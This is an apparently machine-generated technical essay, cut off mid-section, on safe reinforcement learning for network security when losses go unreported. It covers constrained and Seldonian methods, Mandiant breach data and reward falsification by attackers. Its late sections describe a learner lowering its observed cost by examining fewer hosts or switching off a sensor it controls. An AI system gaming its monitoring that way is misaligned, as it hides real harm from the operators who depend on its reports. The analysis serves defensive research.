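# Safe reinforcement learning for security when the reward is rarely observed

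## Reinforcement learning, safety limits and a security example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Unlike an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, it is not given the right answers in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to keep the system performing reasonably, to respect safety constraints, or both, during training or in use.

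Computer security seems well suited to reinforcement learning because the defender of a network makes similar decisions every day under uncertainty, and a bad decision may do little harm today and a great deal next month. But reinforcement learning needs rewards that reflect the outcomes of those decisions, and in security many of the worst outcomes go unreported because the attacker hides them or nobody looks.

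### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the learner sees the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state.

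"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this as a requirement that the designer's description of the state must meet. A robot that has only its current camera image cannot determine how fast it is moving, so two identical images may lead to different futures. Similarly, a single failed login is hard to interpret without a record of the two hundred that preceded it.

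A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards that a run produces, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which may mean giving up reward now for more later. Bista gives the example of a drone that serves phone users from the air. It earns the most reward by hovering over the crowd, but only until its battery runs out.

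Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, shows where the reward enters. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it moves that estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what has just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

Here $s'$ is the new state. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) state in *Beyond Optimism* that the estimates become correct when the learner visits every pair of state and action infinitely often and $\alpha$ follows a suitable schedule. The formula also needs a value for $r$ at every step and has no provision for a missing one.

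### Putting a limit on harm

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever harm occurs, but Bista warns against relying on this. With a penalty of 100 for a collision, a learner may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than 100 in other rewards, or if the designer has set the scale wrongly.

The constrained MDP keeps two accounts instead. Each step yields a reward and, separately, a cost, and a budget $d$ caps the expected total of the cost:

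$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum for costs. In one of Bista's exercises, the cost budget is 8, and one policy returns 90 at a cost of 12 while another returns 70 at a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks the first policy higher because it has the larger return, but only the second is allowed in the constrained problem because the first exceeds the budget.

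The budget limits expected cost, which is an average over many runs, so a policy can respect it and still do terrible damage in one of them, such as losing a hospital's records. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe other limits, such as requiring the total cost to stay under the bound with at least a chosen probability, but they find that most methods work with cumulative cost. García and Fernández list three drawbacks of the constrained methods they survey. The threshold is hard to choose, since a loose one permits too much and a tight one too little. The methods tie risk to the return or its variance, which does not suit most risky problems. They also do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

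### The price on cost

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a price. The price, written $\lambda$ and never negative, says how much reward a unit of cost must be worth. For any given price the learner faces an ordinary problem, because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, it can train with standard methods on the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm then measures the cost of the resulting policy and corrects the price:

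$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

$\hat{J}_C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The penalty weight rises when measured cost exceeds $d$, so the next policy update penalises harm more heavily, and falls when measured cost is below $d$. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, calls alternating between policy and penalty updates the canonical first-order approach and says it underlies many safe algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained version of a widely used training method.

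Bista's two policies show how the rule behaves. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta = 0.1$ and the learner can only pick one policy or the other, it picks the first. That policy's cost of 12 is 4 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.4. The second policy becomes the better choice only when $\lambda$ passes 20/7, or about 2.86, which takes eight corrections, all made while the first policy is running. After the switch, the measured cost is 5, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.3 at each correction, and the learner soon returns to the first policy. In the long run, it uses the first policy in three rounds out of seven, and the average cost exactly equals the budget of 8.

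A real learner changes its policy more gradually than this, but the swings are a known problem. Bista notes that violations continue when the penalty weight reacts too slowly, and that the policy becomes overcautious when the weight reacts too sharply. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the weight can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

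The rule also assumes that the measured cost is accurate. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a method of this kind can exceed its budget when the learner cannot see the full state and must rely on a window of recent observations and actions. One part of the bound shrinks as the window grows, and another shrinks with more training rounds. The error in the cost estimate is a separate term, which more rounds do not reduce. The guarantee covers the average over all the policies tried in training, so it does not ensure that the last one is safe. The main experiment used exact policy evaluation on a grid of 49 cells. This is a good way to check the theory, but it is rather far from a network where missed intrusions would keep the measured cost, and therefore the penalty, too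 low.

### Sparse, delayed, unobserved and inaccurate rewards

Zaccaria and colleagues hide the state from their learner. Hiding the reward is a different problem, which most of the theory does not cover. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) observes that the traditional model assumes the learner always sees its rewards, and that researchers have mostly applied partial observability to states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) draws the same distinction between a partly visible state and a reward that may not be visible at all. People who say that a security problem has "poor feedback" may mean any of four things, which have different remedies.

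A sparse reward is always visible but is zero at most steps. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on guiding a learner with a language model, describes the typical case, in which the reward stays at zero until the learner reaches its goal. For example, a security program might hunt for a test intruder planted by the company's own staff. It scores 1 when it finds the intruder and 0 at every other step, and each 0 is the true reward for that step even though it is uninformative.

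When a reward is delayed, an action affects the score only several steps later. For example, a defender might leave a stolen password active on the first of the month, and ransomware might lock the file server on the twentieth. The learner sees the full loss but cannot tell which of its earlier decisions caused it. This difficulty, called credit assignment, also arises with sparse rewards.

An unobserved reward is a gain or loss that occurs without any report to the learner. For example, an intruder copies a company's customer database and the company never finds out. Parisi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a corridor that has a small coin at one end, a large coin at the other, and a button that reveals what the coins are worth. Pressing it reduces the learner's total reward. A learner that takes a coin without pressing the button still earns the reward but doesn't see its value. The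 best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, because unseen rewards still count towards the total. Parisi and colleagues use a special symbol for "no reward shown", distinct from zero. A security log usually has no such symbol, so a day with an undetected theft and a day without one leave the same blank line. A program that reads the blank as zero will wrongly record the day of the theft as a day without a loss.

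An inaccurate reward arrives, but with the wrong value. For example, an analyst may close a genuine alert as a false alarm, or an intruder may disable a scanner so that it keeps reporting an infected machine as clean. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) studies a mild version of this problem, in which an automated judge looks at a screen and sometimes errs about whether a program has finished its task. The paper builds on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which showed that designers can correct the rewards to be right on average if they can estimate how often each true value turns into each reported value. This correction helps with a judge that makes occasional mistakes, but it may fail against an opponent who can change the error rates at will.

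How an incident is classified can depend on what happens afterwards. A theft is a delayed loss if it is discovered eight months later and an unobserved loss if it is never discovered, so nobody can tell which it will be on the day it happens.

### A defender with three choices

A small example illustrates these distinctions. Once a day, a defender checks a company's computers, or hosts, and decides whether to wait, investigate or isolate each host from the network. On a given day, 2% of hosts are compromised, meaning an intruder controls them. A compromised host raises an alert with probability 0.2 and a clean one with probability 0.01. Isolating a host carries a penalty of 1 because somebody cannot work, and leaving a compromised host running carries a penalty of 20. Investigating gives the defender more information about the host but takes an analyst's time. The example does not specify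 a penalty for investigating.

The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real network. The example also treats each day separately and assumes that isolation stops all of that day's damage. In practice, an intruder who stays will often spread to other machines.

Take 10,000 checks, each of one host on one day. In 200 of them the host is compromised, and 40 of those hosts raise an alert while 160 stay silent. Of the 9,800 checks on clean hosts, 98 produce an alert as well. The defender therefore sees 138 alerts, of which 40, or about 29%, are genuine. Three simple policies, none of which investigates, give these totals:

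| Policy | Disruption from isolating | Damage from intruders | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Isolate every host that raises an alert | 138 | 3,200 | 3,338 |
| Isolate every host | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The last row shows why this section applies the word "safe" to both harms. Cutting off every host defeats every intruder but does two and a half times as much harm as doing nothing. Some definitions would still count it as safe. Gu and colleagues cite one in which people label certain states unsafe and a learner is safe if it never reaches them. If the only state labelled unsafe is "compromised and still running", a learner could meet this definition by leaving the company with no working computers. García and Fernández's definition suits the defender better because it allows for reasonable performance alongside the constraints.

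The middle policy is the best of the three. The defender learns of its 138 units of disruption at once, because people whose machines have gone offline call to complain. The other 3,200 units, 96% of the true loss, are damage from the 160 compromised hosts that raised no alert, and nothing in that day's records identifies those hosts. If alerts are the only sign of an intruder, the detection probability $p$, the chance that a loss which has occurred gets reported, is 0.2, and the true alerts are mixed with 98 false ones.

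As a constrained MDP, the example would have a reward of −1 for each isolation and a cost of 20 for each compromised host left running. The expected cost per check is 0.40 for always waiting and 0.32 for isolating on every alert, so a budget of 0.35 would rule out the first policy but allow the second. But to apply that budget, the defender must count the compromised hosts left running, and four in five compromised hosts raise no alert.

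## Finding out which losses the defender can see

Before choosing a learning method, a designer should find out which of the policy's effects will ever reach the learner as a reward or a cost. This feedback audit starts with a list of every gain and loss that the policy should affect, whether or not anyone measures it today. A list based on the existing logs would leave out any loss that is never logged.

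For each item on the list, the designer asks five questions:

1. Who or what reports it?
2. When it happens, how often does a report arrive?
3. How late does the report arrive?
4. Does the defender's own action change the chance of seeing it?
5. Can an attacker alter or suppress the report?

Here are the answers for the defender who isolates every host that raises an alert. The amounts are totals over the same 10,000 checks.

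| Gain or loss | Who reports it | How often | How late | Effect of the defender's action | Can an intruder alter the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption from isolating hosts (138) | People who cannot work | Nearly always | Same day | Arises only if the defender isolates | Sometimes, by posing as an employee |
| Damage prevented on hosts that raised an alert (800) | An analyst who examines the isolated host | Only if someone looks | Hours or days | Isolation stops the damage, so nobody sees how large it would have been | Yes, by wiping traces |
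| Damage on compromised hosts that stayed silent (3,200) | Nobody that day; later, perhaps an outsider or the intruder | Unknown | Days to years, or never | Investigating may reveal it | Yes, by wiping traces |
| Analysts' time | The team's work records | Nearly always | Same day | Arises only if the defender investigates | Hardly, though decoy alerts can add to the work |
| Attacks that never start because the defence looks strong | Nobody | Never | Never | A stronger defence may leave fewer traces | There is no report to alter |

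The defender gets prompt, reliable reports only about the losses caused by acting. Somebody has to examine the host to learn what isolation achieved or what losses waiting caused.

The second question is the hardest to answer because it concerns events that nobody saw. One approach is to have a red team, a group that imitates attackers with the company's permission, break into a known number of hosts and count the alerts. If it compromises 50 hosts and 10 raise an alert, the estimated detection probability is 0.2, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. A defender with 40 confirmed alerts could therefore have from about 80 to 320 other compromised hosts that raised no alert. The estimate also applies only to the techniques that the red team used, and a real intruder may have better ones.

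### Putting a number on each loss

A designer with a complete list of losses must still decide how to score them. In *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*, a research agenda written for the US National Science Foundation, McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) observe that a reward function is usually straightforward to write for a game but not for a security application, and they treat how to write one for security as an open research question. They also report that security research lacks ground truth and large datasets, especially of anomalies. Although reinforcement learning still needs a reward, they are hopeful about it, partly because it needs fewer labelled examples to start with.

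The agenda is based on a workshop with 87 participants, most of them academics, and some passages come directly from the discussion notes. The agenda is good evidence of what researchers find difficult, but it does not measure how often badly designed rewards cause failures.

One way round the problem is to score something the defender can count. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats the known flaws in a piece of software as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when somebody discovers or creates it and leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. At each step, the learner decides how much effort to put into patching, up to a fixed limit. Its objective penalises the number of open flaws, the effort used, and sudden changes in effort.

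Yun and colleagues tested the method on a record of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects. Their learned policy cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% compared with existing practice, on the same overall budget. The record gives each flaw's severity, the type of crash it caused, and when it was reported and fixed. The fields they describe don't include whether anyone exploited the flaw, so the 90% is a useful reduction in exposure but doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. They also report up to 55% fewer successful exploits than under a fixed defence, but this comes from numerical experiments in which the model generates the exploits.

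The number of open flaws can also be a poor guide to harm, because in Yun and colleagues' model a successful attack removes a flaw from the queue just as a patch does. In one of their examples, a cut in patching raised the average backlog by about 10%, from 52.1 to 57.4 on a normalised scale, while breaches rose by about 21%, from 69.7 to 84.2 per unit of time. They say their results extend to a version of the model in which an exploited flaw stays open.

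### Intrusions found late or never

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, published the latest large set of figures on late discovery in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The figures cover the targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025. Intruders stayed undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had taken remote IT jobs. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, averaged 393 days.

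Mandiant also recorded how victims first learned of the breach:

| Source of the first notice | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

In nearly half of all cases, the victim learned of the incident from someone outside its organisation. Attackers account for a high share of these notifications in ransomware cases because they have to contact the victim to get paid, whereas spies have good reason to stay hidden. A learner that depends on incident reports will therefore tend to receive a fuller account of extortion than of espionage, regardless of how common each is.

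All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, which can make a median much too low. Suppose there are 100 intrusions and the victims eventually discover 60. The median for those 60 falls at about the 30th discovery, but the median for all 100 falls at about the 50th, among the slowest of the cases found. If victims discover fewer than half, the true median has no finite value because most intrusions are never discovered. The percentages above also can't be used as the detection probability $p$, since calculating $p$ requires a count of the missed intrusions.

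The rise in the median from 11 to 14 days is also hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes it largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. The median would also rise if investigators uncovered many old intrusions that year, even if intruders had become no better at hiding. The share of breaches that victims found themselves did rise, from 43% to 52%.

When an intrusion is discovered late, the records that would link the loss to an earlier decision are also gone. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. In an average BRICKSTORM case, the logs from roughly the first 300 days of the intrusion no longer exist by the time anyone finds the intruder. The defender can then record the loss, but can't tell what the network looked like when the intruder arrived or how the policy responded.

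Some equipment keeps few records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, explains that routers and similar devices have little storage and cannot run the usual monitoring tools, so investigators may find little evidence to confirm an intrusion. Mandiant adds that a victim who cannot establish what was stolen may have to assume and disclose the worst case. If the defender records that assumption as the loss from the breach, it replaces an unobserved loss with an inaccurate one.

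### Losses that depend on where the defender looks

Investigation produces labels, which confirm whether a host was compromised or clean. In the running example, suppose analysts have time to investigate 50 of the 138 alerts. The other 88 alerts get no label, and neither do the 9,862 checks that raised no alert. If analysts choose the 50 at random, the labels represent the alerts fairly, but not the hosts that raised no alert. In practice, analysts will usually pick the alerts that look most serious, and then the labels do not represent even the alerts. Learning from such labels needs special rules, which a later section covers.

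Mandiant's cases show how an alert that looks minor can matter. Some criminal groups specialise in gaining a foothold through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, then hand it to another group for the main attack. The median time from the first break-in to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An earlier compromise was the most common way into a network in ransomware cases, at 30%. Mandiant warns that organisations looking only for high-impact tactics often miss the early stage because it resembles ordinary malware. A team that closes such alerts unread has no labels for some of the alerts that matter most.

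Wildlife rangers have the same problem, because a patrol finds and removes only some of the wire snares that poachers hide in the undergrowth. Suppose that rangers have a 0.2 probability of spotting each snare on each patrol. One valley has 100 snares and gets one patrol, which finds 20 on average. Another has 40 snares and gets four patrols, which find about 24 in total. Judging by these counts, the second valley has the worse poaching problem, although the first had more than twice as many snares and still has about 80, compared with about 16 in the second. To compare the valleys, the rangers need to record where and how often they searched as well as what they found. Similarly, a security team needs to know which hosts its analysts examined, including those where they found nothing.

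A company's logs cannot count the attacks that criminals were deterred from attempting. Email phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running malware, fell from 14% to 6% of the initial break-ins that Mandiant identified between 2024 and 2025, while voice phishing by telephone rose to 11%. Kutscher links the change to better automated controls on email. If he is right, part of the benefit of those controls is that criminals sent fewer messages. We cannot confirm this from the percentages, because they are shares of successful intrusions. Email's share would also fall if criminals sent as many messages as before and the filters stopped more of them, or if other routes into the network grew.

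Rare events are a separate difficulty, because even a perfect monitor will record few of them. A company with a 10% chance of a ransomware attack each year has a 73% chance of going three years without one. If it does, its records will look the same as those of a company with no risk. Averages from short records can also mislead when a few cases are extreme. Yun and colleagues found that the time taken to fix a flaw has a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays are much more common than the usual exponential model predicts. A short record may contain none of those delays and make the typical exposure look shorter than it is.

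### When an attacker can change the report

The missing reports discussed so far have mostly been accidents of monitoring, but intruders also remove evidence deliberately. Mandiant describes groups that clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct when data left the network. A survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) sorts attacks by whether they target the state the learner sees, the action it takes, the environment or the reward. In its example of a reward attack, a rival changes a self-driving car's score from +1 to −1. An intruder who wipes a log may change both the state and the reward the learner receives.

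Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study the case in which only the cost is false. Their learner minimises cost rather than maximising reward. It sees the true state and chooses its own actions, but an attacker sits between it and the environment and replaces each true cost $c$ with a false one, $\tilde{c}$. They define four levels of attacker knowledge:

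- An omniscient attacker knows how the environment behaves and the true cost of every action in every state.
- A peer attacker sees what the learner would see without the attack.
- An ignorant attacker sees only past costs.
- A blind attacker sees nothing.

Even a knowledgeable attacker may be limited to changing costs by a bounded amount, reversing their sign at certain times, or falsifying them in certain states. An intruder who controls the monitoring software on a few hosts fits the last case quite well.

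Huang and Zhu call an attack stealthy if the same action in the same state always produces the same false cost. Such an attack is hard to detect because the reports never contradict each other. They prove that Q-learning still converges under a stealthy attack when the false costs are bounded, so a designer who watches only for stable estimates gets no warning. The error in the final estimates has a limit:

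$$\|\tilde{Q}^* - Q^*\| \le \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\|\tilde{c} - c\|$$

$Q^*$ is the table of values the learner would reach with true costs, $\tilde{Q}^*$ is the one it reaches with false costs, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The double bars stand for the largest difference between matching entries. With $\beta = 0.9$, falsifying the cost by 1 at each step can shift an estimate by up to 10.

The bound also gives a margin of safety. If the estimates must move by at least $D$ before the learner adopts the attacker's preferred policy, no falsification smaller than $(1-\beta)D$ can cause the switch. When two actions have nearly equal values, $D$ is small and a slight falsification may be enough.

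The running example treats each day separately, so $\beta$ is 0 and the value of an action is its average cost. Among hosts that raise an alert, isolation costs 1, while waiting costs 5.80 on average because 40 of the 138 are compromised. An intruder who can only hide damage must bring the reported average cost of waiting below 1. That means hiding 34 of the 40 losses, since the remaining six losses of 20 average 0.87 over 138 checks. This would be a lot of work for an outsider but possibly very little for someone who controls the system that collects the reports.

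Huang and Zhu show that an attacker who can falsify costs in only some states may still be able to steer the learner to a chosen policy in every state, whatever the true costs are. Whether this is possible depends on the transitions between states, because a false cost in one state changes the value of every state that leads to it. Their proof puts no limit on the false costs, so capping the cost values that the learner accepts would make the attack harder. In an audit, tampered sensors on a few hosts could affect decisions about hosts whose own reports are accurate.

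Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, start from a different assumption about the attacker's power. In their threatened Markov decision process, the adversary's action $b$ helps to determine both the true reward and the next state. The defender learns a value $Q(s,a,b)$ for each combination of state, own action and adversary's action. To choose an action, it averages over its beliefs about what the adversary will do:

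$$Q(s,a) = \sum_b p(b \mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)$$

The defender can form these beliefs from how often the adversary has made each move. If the adversary is more strategic, the defender can model it as a learner that has its own table of values and may in turn model the defender. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua call this level-$k$ thinking, where $k$ is the number of layers of reasoning.

An expanded version, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019), tested the idea on a game with two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The adversary tracks the defender's recent choices and puts the prize in the box it expects the defender to avoid. An ordinary Q-learner ended with a reward of about −20. A defender that predicted the adversary from its recent moves reached about 0, and one that modelled it as another learner reached about 40, even though the real adversary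 did not learn in the way the model assumed. More layers of reasoning did not always help. A level-3 defender failed to exploit a level-1 opponent because it overestimated the opponent's foresight. A defender that kept several models of the opponent and updated the probability of each solved this problem. The proof of convergence covers only an adversary whose policy stays fixed.

These results depend on an assumption, stated by Gallego and colleagues, that each side sees the other's action and reward after every move. In the box game they relax part of this by guessing that the adversary's reward is the opposite of the defender's, but the defender still sees where the adversary put the prize. The assumption is reasonable for their example of air combat, where pilots can study an opponent's manoeuvres in a replay. A network defender would need an equally complete record at the end of each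 day, including the compromised hosts that raised no alert.

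## How safe learning goes wrong when losses are missed

Most safe methods estimate a policy's harm from recorded rewards and costs. When four in five losses go unrecorded, these methods apply their limits only to the recorded fifth, and nothing in their calculations indicates a problem.

### Where each method reads its losses

The Lagrangian method uses recorded cost in both the adjusted reward that trains the policy and the measured total that updates the penalty weight. Missed losses make the cost too low in both.

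Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has no penalty weight that drifts up and down between updates. At each update it looks for the policy with the most reward among those that stay close to the current policy $\pi_k$ and satisfy

$$\hat{J}_C(\pi_k) + \hat{\Delta}_C \le d$$

The first term is the measured cost of the current policy, and $\hat{\Delta}_C$ is the predicted change in cost from switching to the new policy. CPO predicts that change from the costs that followed each action in recent runs. If only one loss in five is recorded, both terms are on average a fifth of their true size.

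Seldonian methods, named after a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's novels, return a policy only if it passes a statistical safety test. The designer writes a function $g$ that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and picks a tolerated chance of error $\delta$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives the requirement as

$$\Pr\bigl(g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

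where $D$ is the data and $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and another to test it. If it cannot show with enough confidence that $g$ is at or below zero, it returns "No Solution Found", which the framework counts as safe. In a company, that outcome would mean keeping the existing defence, and an intruder may already have found a way past it.

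The idea predates *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which describes earlier work on digital marketing that guaranteed, with a chosen probability, that a policy's return would reach a chosen minimum. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to programs that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and the 2025 work on human feedback applies it to language models, where the cost comes from people's judgements. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes a related approach that limits expected risk and can make an otherwise unsafe policy usable by rejecting some of its proposals. All of these methods still need data that show when harm occurred.

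A safety test that accounts for chance can still approve an unsafe policy if losses are missing from the record. Suppose a company accepts a policy only if it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of runs end in a loss. A candidate policy causes a loss in 15% of runs, but only one in five of those losses produces a report, so the record shows losses in about 3% of runs. A standard upper bound adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to this rate, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\delta = 0.05$. With 1,000 runs, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, the bound is 6.9%, and the test rejects the policy. With 4,000 runs, the margin is 1.9 points, the bound is 4.9%, and the policy passes. The extra data turned a correct rejection into a wrong approval because it shrank the margin for chance, which had partly made up for the missing losses.

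These three families therefore do assume an accurate signal, as is commonly claimed of safe methods. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) state in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that existing methods of the kind they study rely on data free from errors, missing entries and malicious attacks. The assumption is not universal, since a shield, which blocks actions by checking them against a model of the system, need not use recorded losses.

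### A budget of one becomes a budget of five

The simplest version of the failure takes one line of algebra. Suppose that each loss produces a report with probability $p$, whatever the defender does, and that there are no false reports. A policy with true cost $J_C$ then has a measured cost of $pJ_C$ on average. The learner keeps the measured cost within the budget, so

$$p\,J_C \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J_C \le \frac{d}{p}$$

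If a company sets a budget of 1 intrusion a month but detects only one in five, it has in effect allowed 5. A Lagrangian learner would stop raising the penalty on intrusions once detected intrusions fell to 1 a month.

With a fixed penalty instead of a budget, the damage from missed losses appears suddenly. In the running example, isolating a host that has raised an alert incurs a loss of 1, while waiting incurs an average loss of 5.80. If a fifth of the losses from waiting are reported, the average observed loss from waiting is 1.16, and a learner still isolates these hosts. Once the reported share $p$ falls below about 0.17, that average drops below 1 and the learner leaves all of them running.

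If the company knows $p$, it can divide the number of reported losses by $p$. At $p = 0.2$, each reported loss counts as five, and the corrected count is right on average but much noisier. Suppose losses occur independently at an average of one a month. The monthly count has a variance of 1 with full reporting, while the corrected count has a variance of 5, so the company needs five times as many months of data to estimate the average equally well. About 82% of months have no reported losses, and most of the others have one, which counts as five. A Lagrangian learner that updates monthly would therefore lower its penalty most of the time and raise it sharply after each report.

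Any error in $p$ also carries over to the result. The red-team exercise described earlier narrowed $p$ only to between about 0.11 and 0.33, so one reported loss a month could mean about three to nine real ones.

### Correcting for false reports as well

Dividing by $p$ is a special case of the noise correction mentioned earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) develops this correction for rewards that are reported with errors. It uses a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that each true reward is reported as each possible value. If the matrix is invertible, its inverse can convert each reported reward into a surrogate whose average equals the true reward.

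With only two outcomes, the formulas are short. Score a loss as −1 and no loss as 0. Let $m$ be the probability that a loss goes unreported and $f$ the probability that a harmless event produces a false report. The surrogate rewards are

$$\text{report: } -\frac{1-f}{1-f-m} \qquad\qquad \text{no report: } +\frac{f}{1-f-m}$$

When $f = 0$ and $m = 1-p$, these become $-1/p$ and 0, which is division by $p$ again. In the running example, $m$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.01, so each alert scores −5.21 and each silent check scores +0.053. Over 10,000 checks, the 138 alerts contribute −719 and the 9,862 silent checks contribute +519. The total is −200, which matches the 200 compromised hosts exactly. Dividing the 138 alerts by 0.2 would have given 690, because most of those alerts are false. The small bonus for each silent check cancels the false alarms on average, but it doesn't help identify which hosts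 are compromised.

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with $1/(1-f-m)^2$, which is about 28 in this example. The correction breaks down as $f + m$ approaches 1, because a report becomes almost equally likely whether or not a loss has occurred. In experiments on five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used training method, by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. Those error rates are well below that of a defender who misses 80% of intrusions.

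Wang and colleagues can estimate the error rates during training from repeated reports of the reward for the same action in the same state. This works only if the true reward is the same each time, but in security the same alert on the same host may be genuine one day and false the next.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) presents a successor that removes some of these requirements. It divides the range of rewards into bands and trains a classifier to predict, from each state and action, which band the reported reward will fall into. The learner receives a reward from the most likely band. The method also estimates how many bands to use, so the designer doesn't have to know how the errors are structured. Its return was the highest, or within 5% of the highest, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11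 for the best earlier method.

Choosing the most likely report makes sense when most reports are correct. But with $p = 0.2$, the most likely report after a real loss is "no loss". The classifier would then treat the few real detections as noise and replace them with zeros, leaving the learner with less information than before.

Both methods also assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward. A defender's own decisions can change that chance.

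### When the policy changes what the defender sees

Imagine two policies. Under policy A, analysts examine many hosts every day. Under policy B, they examine very few, and intruders do better.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions a month | 2 | 4 |
| Share that produce a report | 80% | 10% |
| Intrusions reported | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrected with one shared $p$ of 1/3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Corrected with each policy's own $p$ | 2 | 4 |

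A learner that minimises reported intrusions picks B. If it has a budget of 1 a month, it rejects A for exceeding the budget and accepts B, which has twice as many actual intrusions. It has learned by trial and error not to look for intrusions, even though every report it received was true and nobody tampered with the data.

Measured cost is the number of intrusions multiplied by the detection probability, so halving either one halves it. Examining fewer hosts is easier than preventing intrusions, and it saves analysts' time. Any reward for saving time would push the learner further towards B. In this example, B could allow almost 16 intrusions a month before its measured cost exceeded A's.

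Dividing both counts by the same $p$ does not help, because it leaves their order unchanged. The table uses the true overall rate of 1/3 (2 reports from 6 intrusions) for both policies, and B still ranks first. The company needs a separate estimate for each policy, and B's is harder to get. If a red team compromises 50 hosts under a policy that detects 10% of intrusions, it should expect about five alerts, which is too few for a precise estimate.

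Missed losses can also make better monitoring look like a failure. A new sensor that raises the detection probability $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the number of reported intrusions even if the true number stays the same. A learner that controls the sensor may learn that switching it off lowers the observed cost again. One precaution is to keep part of the monitoring outside the learner's control, for example by having analysts examine a random sample of hosts every day whatever the policy recommends.

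### When nothing can contradict a false reward

The effect in policy B is an example of a more general problem, in which errors in the observed reward differ from one state to another. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem by giving each state a function that turns the true reward into the observed one. It measures a learner by its regret, the amount of true reward the learner loses compared with a policy that knows the environment from the start.

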